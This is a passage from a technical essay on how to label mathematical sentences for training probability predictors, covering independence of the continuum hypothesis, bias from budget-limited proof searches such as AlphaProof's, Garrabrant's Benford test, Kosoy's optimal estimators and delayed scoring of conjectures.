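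The theorem also allows a different ordering for each sentence. No single computable ordering can work even for all true Π1 sentences, because it would give a consistent theory with a computable list of axioms that proves them all, and no such theory exists. Gödel hoped that mathematicians would keep finding new axioms by insight rather than computation, but Leonid Levin has argued that no realistic process, even a random one, could complete arithmetic.

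### Whether the continuum hypothesis has a truth value

Gödel held that set theory describes a definite reality, so the continuum hypothesis is either true or false, and its independence shows only that ZFC describes that reality incompletely. His best argument is that we can accept new axioms because of their consequences, much as we accept a theory in physics. The set theorist John Steel, quoted by Walsh, observes that natural theories beyond a certain strength agree even about a large class of statements about real numbers, which gives this argument some support.

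That class does not include the continuum hypothesis, which is about arbitrary sets of real numbers. Of two well-studied axioms, the axiom of constructibility implies the hypothesis and the proper forcing axiom refutes it. The philosopher Penelope Maddy recommends choosing axioms that make set theory as strong as possible, but ZFC plus the hypothesis and ZFC plus its negation are equally strong, so her rule does not directly decide between them.

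Feferman thought that every sentence of arithmetic is definitely true or false, but that the continuum hypothesis may not be. In his view, everyone has a clear idea of the sequence 0, 1, 2 and so on, but the idea of an arbitrary set of natural numbers is too vague to settle how many such sets there are.

In *Which Undecidable Mathematical Sentences Have Determinate Truth Values?*, Hartry Field tried to explain where the difference comes from. His argument, as Franzen (1998) summarises it in *Comments on a paper by Hartry Field*, starts from an assumption about the physical world. Field assumes that if a sequence of events has a first and a last member, and any two of its events are at least a second apart, then it is finite, and that such sequences can have any finite length. A collection is then finite if and only if its members can be paired with different events in some such sequence.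 Since words such as "event" and "second" have definite meanings, Field concludes that "finite" does too, and therefore "natural number", whereas nothing comparable fixes the meaning of "arbitrary set".

Franzen objects that the assumption contains the word "finite", so it cannot make that word determinate for someone who doubts that it is. Field (1998), in *Franzen on "which undecidables have determinate truth value"*, concedes that the assumption would not persuade such a person. He was writing for people who believe "finite" is determinate but wonder how it could be, given that everything we accept about it also holds in nonstandard models.

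If the physical assumption fails, for example because time is too short for arbitrarily long sequences, Field thinks we may have to accept that "finite" is indeterminate. This would affect arithmetic too. Simpson (1998), in *Hartry Field's argument concerning "determinate truth"*, quotes Charles Silver's claim that if Goldbach's conjecture is undecidable in PA, it must be true, because a counterexample would let PA refute it. Field replies that this argument works only if "natural number" is determinate. *Simpson's query on my response to Silver* (1998) considers, without endorsing, the view that sentences undecidable in the strongest theory we accept have no determinate truth value.

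Joel David Hamkins argues that there are many set-theoretic universes, with the continuum hypothesis true in some and false in others. His best argument is that set theorists know how to pass from a universe where the hypothesis holds to one where it fails, and back again, and have worked in both. If they accepted an axiom that settled the question, they would have to dismiss one side of this experience as an illusion. A defender of Gödel's view can reply that being able to describe alternatives doesn't make them equally real.

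The views lead to different labels:

| View | "PA is consistent" | An arithmetical sentence that no accepted theory settles | Continuum hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 1 | 0 or 1, but unknown | 0 or 1, but unknown |
| Feferman, and Field if his physical assumption holds | 1 | 0 or 1, but unknown | possibly none |
| Truth limited to what the strongest accepted theory settles | 1 | none | none |
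| Hamkins | 1 in every universe | may vary by universe | varies by universe |

There is no agreed way to measure the share of universes in which the hypothesis holds, so Hamkins's view does not readily supply that share as a soft label. Mathematics and Computation's *On indefinite truth values* mentions another option, giving a sentence a truth value between true and false in a Boolean algebra, a structure with operations for "and", "or" and "not". These values need not be numbers, and two of them may have no order between them, so they do not supply a soft label either.

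All four views allow the same labels for sentences that the accepted theory proves or refutes. They differ on what a predictor's output of 0.7 for the continuum hypothesis could mean. On Gödel's view, it could estimate how likely the hypothesis is to be true. If the hypothesis has no truth value, the output can only estimate something else, such as how likely set theorists are to adopt an axiom that implies it.

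### How common independent sentences are

Calude and Jürgensen claim in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?* that independent sentences are not rare, which weakens the case for simply leaving them out of a training set. Their Theorem 5.2 states that the probability that a true sentence of length n is provable in a given sound theory tends to zero as n grows, while the probability that a sentence of length n is true stays above zero.

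Their proof measures the complexity of a sentence by the length of the shortest program that prints it, minus the length of the sentence. They argue that no theorem of a given theory exceeds some fixed complexity. Salehi (2023), in *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability*, gives a counterexample. For any sentence S whose complexity is far above this limit, the sentence "if 0 = 1, then S" is only slightly longer than S, and its shortest program is about as long as the one for S. Its complexity is therefore also above the limit, but every theory of arithmetic proves it.

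The same idea undermines Theorem 5.2. To show that true sentences stay common, Calude and Jürgensen use sentences of the form "no program below a certain length prints x", where x is an arbitrary quoted string. Each sentence is longer than x by a fixed number of symbols, so these sentences make up a fixed share of all strings of a given length. But sentences of the form "0 = 0, or no program below that length prints x" also make up a fixed share, and all of them are provable. joeshipman (2009), in *Arithmetical soundness of ZFC*, makes a similar point about the usual grammars for PA, in which a nonzero fraction of all sentences begin with "0 = 0 or" and are therefore provable.

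In *Ruling Out Short Proofs of Unprovable Sentences is Hard*, Monroe (2023) proves the weaker result that true but unprovable sentences keep a positive share at all large lengths, provided that the notation writes numbers in binary. A string is called random here if no program of half its length or less prints it. Almost all long strings are random, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. For example, there are 2^100 strings of 100 bits but fewer than 2^51 programs of up to 50 bits, so fewer than one in 500 trillion of these strings is not random.

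A sound theory cannot prove of any particular string that it is random if the string is sufficiently long. If it could, a short program could search the theory's proofs for the first string of length n that it proves random, and print that string. The string would then have a short program, so it would not be random. So nearly all sentences of the form "x is random" are true and unprovable when x is long. Each sentence is c bits longer than x, so these sentences make up about 2^(−c) of all strings of their length. This share is positive but could be extremely small, and few of these sentences would interest a mathematician.

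Another way to choose a sentence is to run a random program. Barmpalias, Cenzer and Porter (2018), in *The probability of a computable output from a random oracle*, feed coin flips to a universal machine, which can imitate any other machine, and ask how likely it is to stop after printing a sentence that is undecidable in PA. A computer can approximate this probability ever more closely from below, which is surprising because no program can list the undecidable sentences. But the probability is Martin-Löf random, meaning that its binary digits pass every effective test for randomness, so no program can compute them all.

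This does not show whether undecidable sentences are common. Barmpalias and colleagues point out that the probability that one universal machine produces an undecidable sentence equals the probability that another produces a theorem of PA. The probability of an undecidable sentence therefore depends on the choice of machine, just as the share of undecidable sentences among long sentences depends on the grammar.

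Training sets consist mostly of sentences that people chose to write, which are usually short. Mathematics and Computation's *Are small sentences of Peano arithmetic decidable?* (2006) reports several conjectures by Harvey Friedman that all true small sentences of PA are provable, where size might be measured by the number of distinct variables, for example. If he is right, independent sentences could be common among long random sentences but almost absent from a typical training set.

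### Whether independent sentences need probabilities

Alex Mennen argues that it may be enough to assign probabilities to sentences known to be resolvable, such as claims about the output of a program that is sure to stop. One reason is that probabilities guide bets, and a bet on a sentence nobody can check never pays out. The other is that practical questions seem to concern finite computations. An eavesdropper could read an encrypted message by trying every key, but lacks the time. Someone choosing an encryption system may ask whether any efficient method can break it for keys of all lengths, and the answer could be independent of the usual axioms. But that person only needs to know whether a program below a certain size can break keys of the length in use, which a finite though enormous search would settle.

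Mennen also hopes that leaving out the other sentences would allow better guarantees. Known methods for assigning probabilities to all sentences are guaranteed to give good results only in the long run, with no computable limit on how long that takes.

A commenter replied that general theorems speed up reasoning about finite cases. Suppose a program counts, one by one, the ways to arrange 100 objects, and someone wants to know the first digit of the result. Using the theorem that n objects have n! arrangements, a short multiplication shows that the digit is 9. Mennen answered that the claim is resolvable for any particular n, since one could count the arrangements. That is true, but in practice the answer for 100 objects comes from the general theorem, because nobody could finish the count.

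Goodstein's theorem, which is independent of PA, supports the commenter's point. Someone who accepts it knows that the sequence starting from 4 reaches 0 and doesn't have to compute the more than 10^100,000,000 steps this takes. The example shows that general sentences are useful, but not that they need probabilities. The commenter agreed that another way of reasoning about them might be better.

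The case for leaving out the continuum hypothesis is stronger. Adding either the hypothesis or its negation to ZFC yields no new arithmetical theorems, so neither can settle a question about a finite computation that ZFC leaves open.

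## Labels from a proof search with a limited budget

A builder who wants to leave out the independent sentences has to recognise them first, and no program can list them. Builders usually search for a proof of each sentence and a proof of its negation within a proof budget, which is a fixed limit on time or proof length. They then record the sentence as proved, refuted or unsettled.

One method in *Prove What You Can* (2026) applies this rule to reasoning problems in ordinary language. It translates the premises and a hypothesis into logic, then gives an automatic prover a fixed time to derive the hypothesis and a fixed time to derive its negation. If the prover derives exactly one of them, the method returns the matching label, and otherwise it returns "uncertain". That answer can mean that the premises don't settle the hypothesis, that the proof is too long to find in the time allowed,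 or that the translation was wrong.

Unsettled mathematical sentences have the same ambiguity, because each may be independent or may have a proof that the search missed. The 1s and 0s from the search are correct as long as the base theory proves only truths, so any bias comes from how the builder treats the unsettled sentences.

### Dropping, counting as false, or guessing

Let t be the share of true sentences in a collection. Suppose the search settles a fraction r_T of the true sentences and a fraction r_F of the false ones. It then proves t·r_T of the whole collection and refutes (1 − t)·r_F. If the builder drops the unsettled sentences, the share of true ones among those left is

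a = t·r_T / (t·r_T + (1 − t)·r_F)

The effect is easier to see in odds, the ratio of true to false sentences:

a/(1 − a) = t/(1 − t) × r_T/r_F

Dropping the sentences that the search leaves unsettled multiplies the odds that a sentence is true by r_T/r_F, where r_T and r_F are the fractions of true and false sentences that the search settles. If it settles a larger fraction of the false sentences, true sentences will be underrepresented in the training set.

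For example, if the search settles 300 of 600 true sentences and 300 of 400 false ones, then r_T is 0.5 and r_F is 0.75. The odds that a sentence is true therefore fall from 1.5 among all sentences to 1 among the settled ones. The unsettled share, u, is 0.4.

| Treatment of unsettled sentences | Average label | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | t·r_T / (t·r_T + (1 − t)·r_F) | 50% |
| Count them as false | t·r_T | 30% |
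| Give each the soft label s | t·r_T + s·u | 30% + 40% × s |
| Correct labels for all | t | 60% |

The right soft label is 0.75, because 300 of the 400 unsettled sentences are true. But the search does not show how many of them are true, so a builder can't work out this label from it. A soft label of 0.5 gives an average of 50%, the same as dropping the unsettled sentences, so it is no more neutral than dropping them. Without a further assumption, any share of the unsettled sentences could be true, so the search shows only that between 30% and 70% of all the sentences are true.

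One way to choose s is to take a random sample of the unsettled sentences and run a much longer proof search on each. If a search with 100 times the budget settles all 40 sentences in such a sample and 30 of them are true, 0.75 is a reasonable estimate for the rest. If it settles only some of them, the fraction of true sentences among the others is still unknown.

### When dropping is harmless

A predictor trained with log loss learns a separate frequency for each group of sentences it cannot distinguish, so the formula applies within each group. Dropping unsettled sentences does no harm if r_T and r_F are equal in every group that contains both true and false sentences, which means that whether the search settles a sentence is independent of its truth, given the predictor's input. The search may settle 90% of short sentences and 5% of long ones, as long as it settles true and false sentences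 of each length at the same rate. It must also settle some sentences in every group, or the predictor has no labels to learn from there.

A search can settle true and false sentences at equal rates over the whole collection and still produce labels that depend only on logical form. Suppose the collection has 500 Σ1 sentences and 500 Π1 sentences, half of each true, and a search through numbers confirms 200 of the true Σ1 sentences and refutes 200 of the false Π1 sentences. It has settled 40% of the true sentences and 40% of the false ones, and half of the labels are 1, which is the correct share. But every labeled Σ1 sentence has the label 1 and every labeled Π1 sentence has the label 0, as is always the case after such a search.

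Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. In their main example, bail, court records show whether defendants failed to return only for those whom a judge released. Judges notice things that aren't in the records, so released defendants may differ from jailed ones who look the same on file. Similarly, two sentences may look alike to a predictor although one has a short proof and the other does not.

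If the builder searches only for proofs, not refutations, the training set contains some sentences known to be true, and the rest are unlabelled. Machine-learning researchers call this positive-unlabelled learning. Charles Elkan and Keith Noto showed in 2008 that if every positive example has the same chance c of being labelled, a predictor that treats the rest as negative learns c times the true frequency. In the example above, c is 0.5 and the predictor learns 0.3, so dividing by c recovers 0.6. The method requires the search to be equally likely to prove every true sentence, which is implausible when some proofs are much harder than others.

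### What neural provers do with unsettled statements

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for proofs in Lean, learned mostly from statements whose truth nobody had checked. A language model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, with several versions of each problem (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). Even a wrong translation is usable, because AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove it.

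Each attempt looks for either a proof or a disproof, with equal probability. According to the supplement by Hubert and colleagues, the budget starts at 250 simulations, each a single pass through the tree of possible proofs. Each recent failure multiplies the budget by 1.17, up to a limit of 16,000 simulations. Disproved statements are never selected again, and if a statement is still unsolved after eight attempts, its weight in the selection of new tasks drops to a tenth of normal.

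AlphaProof discards failed attempts, so they do not train its network. In the terms used above, this is dropping, although the network does not predict whether a statement is true. It suggests the next step of a proof and estimates how many steps remain. Because it learns these estimates only from completed proofs and disproofs, they may be too optimistic for goals that AlphaProof cannot prove. During training, the share of statements that AlphaProof had proved or disproved rose steadily until only a fraction remained undecided.

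AlphaProof's results at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad show how much r_F can vary. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. For each of these, a language model generated 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each one. It refuted 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6.

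A single soft label would not suit all three problems. Suppose that exactly one of the 500 candidates for each problem is correct. After the search, about six candidates remain for problem 1, so each has about a one in six chance of being correct. For problem 6, about 465 remain, so each has about a one in 465 chance. Dropping the unrefuted candidates would be even worse, because every remaining label would be 0. The full proofs of the correct answers took two to three days each.

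*Spark-Prover-X1* (2025) reports that its training process generated more than 4 million formal statements and that prover models solved only half of them. It breaks each unsolved statement into smaller goals that together imply it, and trains on those goals. The paper describes the unsolved statements as too challenging to prove, but the search may have failed on some because they are false. If a statement is false, at least one of its smaller goals must be false too.

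A Google DeepMind system can work on an open problem without first choosing whether to prove or disprove it. In an example from *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), based on a problem of Paul Erdős, the Lean theorem has the form "answer ↔ claim", with the answer left blank. The system must fill in the blank and prove the equivalence, which means proving the claim if it answers "true" and refuting the claim if it answers "false". Someone still has to check the answer, because copying the claim into the blank would make the equivalence trivial.

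### Why a larger budget does not remove the bias

A larger budget settles more sentences, but it can worsen the bias from dropping the unsettled ones. In the example with 1,000 sentences, suppose a larger budget settles 50 more true sentences and the remaining 100 false ones. The share of true sentences among the settled ones falls from 50% to 47%, further from the correct 60%. If the builder counts unsettled sentences as false, the average label can only rise with the budget, here from 30% to 35%.

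AlphaProof's results on past Olympiad problems show how slowly r_T can grow. Experts translated the problems and their correct answers into Lean, so the statements should all be true, and the share solved estimates r_T. The budgets are measured in time on a TPU, Google's machine-learning processor.

| Budget per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% | 33.2% |
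| 12 TPU-hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% | 43.7% |
| 50 TPU-days | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% | 53.9% |
| 500 TPU-days | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% | 58.3% |

For the two largest budgets, AlphaProof also trained on variants of each problem generated by a language model. The largest budget is 360,000 times the smallest, but the share of problems solved less than doubles. The chance of finding a proof also depends heavily on the subject, which violates a requirement of Elkan and Noto's correction. A predictor trained on the two-minute results, with unsolved problems labeled false, would learn that the probability of a statement being true is about 0.45 in algebra and 0.11 in combinatorics, although all the statements are true.

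Apart from these practical limits, any computable rule for setting the budget will make it too small to find proofs of some theorems. This is because "PA proves this sentence" is a Σ1 claim, and no program can calculate, for every such claim, how far to search before rejecting it.

Gödel's coding technique gives an example of a short sentence whose proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA) are all too long to write down. Let S be the sentence "PA has no proof of S with fewer than 10^100 symbols". If PA had such a proof, S would be false and PA would have proved a falsehood. So if PA proves only truths, S is true and has no proof that short. PA still proves S, because a longer proof can go through every string of fewer than 10^100 symbols and show that none of them is a proof of S.

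ZFC has a much shorter proof of S, because ZFC proves that every theorem of PA is true, and the argument above can then be formalized in ZFC. This is an instance of Gödel's 1936 speed-up theorem. For any suitable stronger theory and any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorems of PA have a proof of length n in the stronger theory but no proof in PA of length f(n) or less. A builder who trusts a stronger theory may therefore get labels from it that no feasible amount of extra searching in PA would provide.

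The sentence S is artificial, but some ordinary-looking theorems also have extremely long proofs. Harvey Friedman found a series of statements about finite trees, one for each number n. PA proves each statement individually, but the length of the shortest proof grows faster with n than the Ackermann function, a standard example of very rapid growth.

### The Benford test

A sentence that would take too much computation to settle may resemble others that are easy to settle. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) studies what a predictor should output in such cases. Its example uses a notation for huge numbers in which 3 ↑¹ k is 3^k, 3 ↑² k is a tower of k 3s, each the exponent of the one below, and each further arrow repeats the previous operation. The number 3 ↑³ 3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s, and probably nobody will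 ever know its first digit.

The number 3 ↑³ 3 is a power of 3, and the first digits of powers of 3 follow Benford's law, under which the digit d comes first with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d). The sensible probability for "the first digit of 3 ↑³ 3 is a 1" is therefore log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301. A program passes the Benford test if its output for "the first digit of 3 ↑ⁿ 3 is a 1" converges to log₁₀ 2 as n grows. The program's running time may grow very fast, but the bound on it uses a fixed number of arrows, so the program cannot calculate 3 ↑ⁿ 3 when n is large.

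A programmer could pass this test by writing 0.301 into the program. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore define a generalised test, which uses a numbered list of all sentences of set theory and a time limit T(N) for the Nth one. An irreducible pattern with probability p is an infinite set of sentences that satisfies three conditions. ZFC settles every sentence in it, a program can recognise its members within the time limit, and no simple program can quickly pick out a subset with a clearly different frequency of theorems. To make the last condition exact, let W be any program that selects sentences from the pattern within the time limit, and let r be the share of theorems among the first m that it selects. Then

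|r − p| < c·K(W)·√(log log m) / √m

where K(W) is the length of W in bits and c is a constant for the whole pattern. If independent coin flips with probability p decided which sentences were theorems, they would almost surely meet this condition. A program passes the generalised test if its outputs converge to p along every irreducible pattern.

If p lies strictly between 0 and 1, the definition implies that a search limited to T(N) steps proves only finitely many sentences in the pattern. Otherwise W could select exactly the sentences that the search proves, and r would be 1. Almost every sentence is therefore still unsettled when the predictor first has to give it a probability. The evidence comes from earlier sentences in the list, which the program can settle once the time limit has grown.

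To find a probability for the Nth sentence, the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues considers each candidate value P together with pairs of short programs X and Y that both accept N. X defines a reference class for the sentence, and Y picks out a part of that class. If F is the share of theorems among the first Q sentences in this part, the score is the larger of two numbers:

B = max( K(X), |F − P|·√Q / (K(Y)·√(log log Q)) )

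The score is high if the reference class is complicated, or if F is further from P than chance would explain. For each P, the algorithm finds the best X against every Y and records the score for the worst Y. It outputs the P with the lowest recorded score.

When the algorithm counts theorems, it stops at the first sentence it cannot settle in time. If it skipped that sentence, it could end up with a frequency for easily settled sentences only, which is the bias that comes from dropping unsettled sentences. But because it stops, a single independent sentence near the start of a class would end the count permanently. This cannot happen within an irreducible pattern, because ZFC settles every sentence there.

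Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the algorithm passes the generalised test. It also passes the original test if the sentences about 3 ↑ⁿ 3 form an irreducible pattern, which is plausible but unproved. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and its probabilities need not satisfy the rules of probability even in the limit. The theorem also assumes that the frequency p holds throughout the pattern, so a builder cannot use it to determine which frequencies among easily checked sentences will continue among harder ones.

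### Optimal polynomial-time estimators

A predictor can also be compared with every other efficient program. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016; Alexander Appel later became a co-author) starts with a bet about a number on a passing licence plate, 7614829. A friend offers ten to one that it is composite. About one in 16 numbers of this size is prime, and checking that it is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 raises the chance that it is prime to a little under a quarter, so the bet is worth taking. The number is 271 × 28,099, so the correct label for the statement that it is prime is 0, but the estimate was reasonable for someone with no time to find the factors.

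Kosoy's definition requires a probability distribution over yes-or-no questions for each size k. Let y be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. A program P whose running time is at most a polynomial in k is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if, for every other such program Q,

E[(P − y)²] ≤ E[(Q − y)²] + ε(k)

Here E is the average over questions of size k, and ε(k) is an error that may depend on Q. In the basic version, ε(k) must shrink faster than 1/k^d for every d. P may be wrong about many questions, but no efficient program can have a noticeably lower Brier score.

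Under some technical conditions, these estimators are calibrated, which means that if questions to which P gives a probability between a and b are common enough, the share of them with the answer yes also lies between a and b in the limit. Any two optimal estimators for the same problem differ very little on average, so the definition nearly determines the probabilities.

One-way functions, from cryptography, are a simple example. Such a function f is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Some yes-or-no properties of x are hard-core, meaning that no efficient program that sees only f(x) can guess them noticeably better than chance. Kosoy proves that always outputting 1/2 is optimal when the input is f(x) and the question is whether x has such a property. A dataset builder can still label as many of these questions as they like by choosing x first, then computing f(x) and the answer.

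Kosoy generalises this idea to samplable problems, for which an efficient program can generate questions together with answer estimates that are correct on average. For these problems, an optimal estimator exists under a weaker limit on the error, and it works much like machine learning. It generates labelled examples, runs every program up to a certain length on them, and uses the program with the smallest squared error to answer the new question. The generated questions must have approximately the same distribution as the questions the estimator will have to answer. Starting from known answers avoids the bias of a limited proof search only if the builder can generate questions with that distribution this way.

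Some problems have no optimal estimator. When there is only one question of each size, an optimal estimator must do almost as well as a program that always outputs 0 and another that always outputs 1. One of those programs is exactly right at each size, so the estimator must be almost exactly right at every size. The Benford sentences are a problem of this kind, with one sentence for each n. An output of 0.301 passes the Benford test but is not optimal in Kosoy's sense, and no optimal estimator exists for these sentences unless an efficient program can work out the first digits. Kosoy also considers programs that receive a short string of extra information for each size. Under the weaker error limit, every problem has an optimal estimator of this type, but there may be no way to compute the strings.

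## Conjectures that are settled later

A proof search that stops at its resource limit leaves some sentences unsettled, but mathematicians may settle them years later. A builder could record a predictor's forecast for an open conjecture, wait for someone to publish a proof or refutation, and then score the forecast. The resulting label is as reliable as the proof behind it. But only conjectures that someone settles produce a score, which affects what the predictor learns.

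### What a delayed score rewards

Applying log loss after ten years, with no penalty if the conjecture is still open, biases the predictor in the same way as dropping the sentences that a limited proof search leaves unsettled. Suppose the conjecture has a 60% chance of being true. If it is true, the chance that someone proves it within ten years is 10%, and if it is false, the chance that someone finds a counterexample in that time is 40%. The overall chance of a proof is then 6% and of a refutation 16%, so the output that minimizes expected loss is 6/22, or about 0.27, although the conjecture is probably true.

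The builder could instead ask for the probabilities that the conjecture will be proved, refuted or still open on a fixed date. Every forecast then gets a score on that date. In the example, the correct answers are 6%, 16% and 78%. But these numbers do not determine the 60%, because they don't show how the 78% divides between true and false conjectures.

### How long conjectures stay open

In 2010 *New Scientist* published an estimate that the P versus NP problem had about a 50% chance of being solved by 2024. The problem is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The estimate was based on how long 18 solved problems had stayed open, and a reader objected that this left out problems that were still open.

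Statisticians call an open conjecture in such a study a censored observation. If someone posed it 80 years before the study, we know only that its waiting time is more than 80 years. Leaving out censored observations makes waiting times look too short and can also remove all variation from the labels. For example, *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists conjectures that mathematicians have proved since 1960, such as the Weil conjectures, posed in 1949 and proved in 1973. A training set built from such a list would contain only the label 1.

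Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, analysed the 144 conjectures on Wikipedia's list of about 160 for which they found the necessary dates. By January 2012, mathematicians had proved or refuted 60 of them, and 84 were still open. In the simplest model that fitted the data, each open conjecture had a constant chance of about 1% a year of being settled, or an average wait of about 100 years.

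Their model also allows for growth in the number of conjectures. The number of new ones rose by about 2% a year, so most conjectures are recent and have had little time to be settled. If waiting times have the density f(τ) and the supply of new conjectures grows at rate a, the waiting times of the solved ones have a density proportional to

e^(−aτ) f(τ)

The extra factor appears because mathematicians posed fewer conjectures τ years before any given solution. If f falls at 1% a year and a is 2%, the density for solved conjectures falls at 3% a year, so their average wait is 33 years, compared with 100 years for all conjectures.

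Hisano and Sornette do not trust their rate much. Other distributions fitted about as well, and the list probably omits many conjectures that took only a few years or decades to settle, because those rarely become famous. They still used the rate to estimate a 41% chance that someone would solve P versus NP by 2024.

That estimate looks too high even if the rate is right. A constant rate of 1% a year gives 41% for the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, to 2024. But the problem had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years when they made the forecast. Under a constant rate, those years don't affect the chance of a later solution, so the chance for the remaining 12 years was about 11%. Letting the rate grow by 2% a year from 2012, in line with the number of mathematicians, raises it only to about 13%.

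Bergal reports a longer wait in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*. The research group AI Impacts collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014, updated their status in 2020, and applied the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method for censored data. For each age at which a conjecture was settled, the method takes the conjectures that were still open and under observation just before that age and calculates the share that stayed open past it. It then multiplies these shares together.

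For example, suppose a study follows ten conjectures. Someone settles one when it is 20 years old. Four others are still open at age 30, when the study stops following them. Someone settles one of the remaining five when it is 50 years old. The estimated share still open after 50 years is 9/10 × 4/5, or 72%. The four conjectures last followed at age 30 count in the first fraction but not in the second, because nobody knows whether they will be settled by age 50.

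An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, the time until half of the conjectures are settled, fitted the AI Impacts data closely. This implies an average wait of about 169 years, compared with 100 years in Hisano and Sornette's study. Bergal warns that people may be more likely to remember old conjectures if someone solved them, and that especially hard ones may become more notable. Both studies therefore describe famous conjectures rather than a random sample of open questions.

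### How few labels arrive

If the yearly rate is λ, the expected number of labels from 100 open conjectures after t years is 100(1 − e^(−λt)). The two fitted curves give:

| Fitted curve | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hisano and Sornette, average wait of 100 years | 9.5 | 39 | 63 |
| Bergal, half-life of 117 years | 5.8 | 26 | 45 |

Ten labels are too few to test a predictor well. Suppose it outputs 0.9 for each of ten conjectures, but conjectures of this kind are true only 70% of the time. There is still a 15% chance that at least nine of the ten turn out to be true, which would make the predictor look accurate. A builder who wanted to train on such labels, rather than just test with them, would need far more, and the predictor would make many related forecasts before the first label arrived. (Logical inductors have a theorem about learning from delayed feedback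 of this kind.)

Machine provers may have made the historical rates obsolete. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tracks 68 conjectures posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. By 29 October, 17 had been solved. At 1% a year, a set of this size would yield about 0.17 labels in three months. The comparison is rough because these conjectures differ from those on Wikipedia, but a hundredfold gap is hard to explain by the choice of conjectures.

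### Strong numerical evidence for false conjectures

A builder might label a conjecture 1 once it has passed a very large number of checks, without waiting for it to be settled. Three claims about prime numbers show how this can fail.

George Pólya conjectured in 1919 that, for every n ≥ 2, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors. Repeated factors count separately, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. The Mertens conjecture covers only numbers with no repeated prime factor. It states that, for every n above 1, the count of such numbers up to n with an even number of prime factors differs from the count with an odd number by less than √n. Tables of primes suggested a third claim, that the smooth estimate li(x) is always higher than π(x), the number of primes up to x.

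| Claim | Proof that it is false | No counterexample | Size of a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pólya's conjecture | Brian Haselgrove, 1958 | below 906,150,257 | 906,150,257 |
| Mertens conjecture | Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele, 1985 | up to 10^16 | none known explicitly, but János Pintz proved in 1987 that one lies below e^(3.21 × 10^64) |
| π(x) is always below li(x) | John Littlewood, 1914 | from 2 up to 10^19 | some lie near 1.4 × 10^316 |

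In all three cases, a mathematician proved that a counterexample exists before anyone had found one. A rule that waits for a proof would have given the correct label of 0, while a search through numbers would still label the Mertens conjecture 1 today. But under the proof rule, a forecast of 0.99 for Pólya's conjecture, made when he posed it, would have gone unscored for 39 years and then incurred a loss of 4.6.

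Mathematicians had reason to doubt Pólya's conjecture and the Mertens conjecture before they were disproved. In 1942 Albert Ingham showed that each would imply relations that seemed unlikely among the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the primes are distributed. Someone who knew his result could have made a better forecast than someone who relied on the numerical evidence alone. Other heuristic arguments can improve forecasts in the same way.

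The three examples don't show how often well-tested conjectures fail, because they are famous for having failed. To estimate that rate, a builder would have to collect conjectures that had passed a similar number of checks by some past date and track what happened to all of them, including those that are still unsettled.

### Conjectures that never return a label

Whitehead's problem is whether every abelian group with a certain property belongs to a simple class called the free abelian groups. It looked like an ordinary question in algebra until Saharon Shelah proved in 1974 that ZFC does not settle it. A builder who had recorded a forecast in 1960 with ZFC as the base theory could never have scored it, but could have stopped waiting for an answer after Shelah's proof.

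The choice of base theory can have the same effect on arithmetical sentences. A dataset builder who accepted only proofs in PA would have no label for Goodstein's theorem, which is not provable in PA.

Independent conjectures also complicate the waiting-time studies. Both fitted curves imply that mathematicians eventually settle every conjecture. If a share c can never be settled, the share still open after t years should instead be

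c + (1 − c)e^(−λt)

which levels off at c. In the early decades this curve can look much like an ordinary exponential with a lower rate. The difference becomes clear only at great ages, where, as Bergal notes, there are few data points. The fitted rates therefore give little information about how many open conjectures are independent.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), the paper that presents the set of 68 conjectures, mentions the Hadwiger–Nelson problem as a possible case. The problem is to find the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 share a colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, though the axioms of ZFC may leave open which. The set includes a separate conjecture for each number. Proving one would refute the other two, so the builder would get three labels from one proof. If the answer is independent of ZFC,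 at least two of the three conjectures would have no label in ZFC.

### Backtesting on conjectures resolved after training

Backtesting avoids the wait by using a model whose training data ends on a known date, called its cutoff. The builder collects conjectures settled after that date, asks the model how likely each one is to be true, and scores the answers. Each conjecture must be worded as it was before it was settled.

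Epoch AI reports that no model it had evaluated by 29 October 2026 had a published cutoff later than June 2026, which was before anyone solved any of the 68 conjectures. The solved conjectures could therefore serve as a backtest for all of those models. Epoch AI, however, measures whether a model can produce a proof or a refutation.

One hazard is that answers can leak to the models being tested. A problem listed as open may already have an answer in an obscure paper, and Scientific American reports that most of the help language models gave with Erdős problems was a form of literature search. Solutions published later can also enter the training data of newer models. Epoch AI suggests removing every conjecture settled before a model's training cutoff and comparing all the models on the rest. This prevents the second kind of leak, but it shrinks the set and leaves mainly the conjectures that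 took longest to solve.

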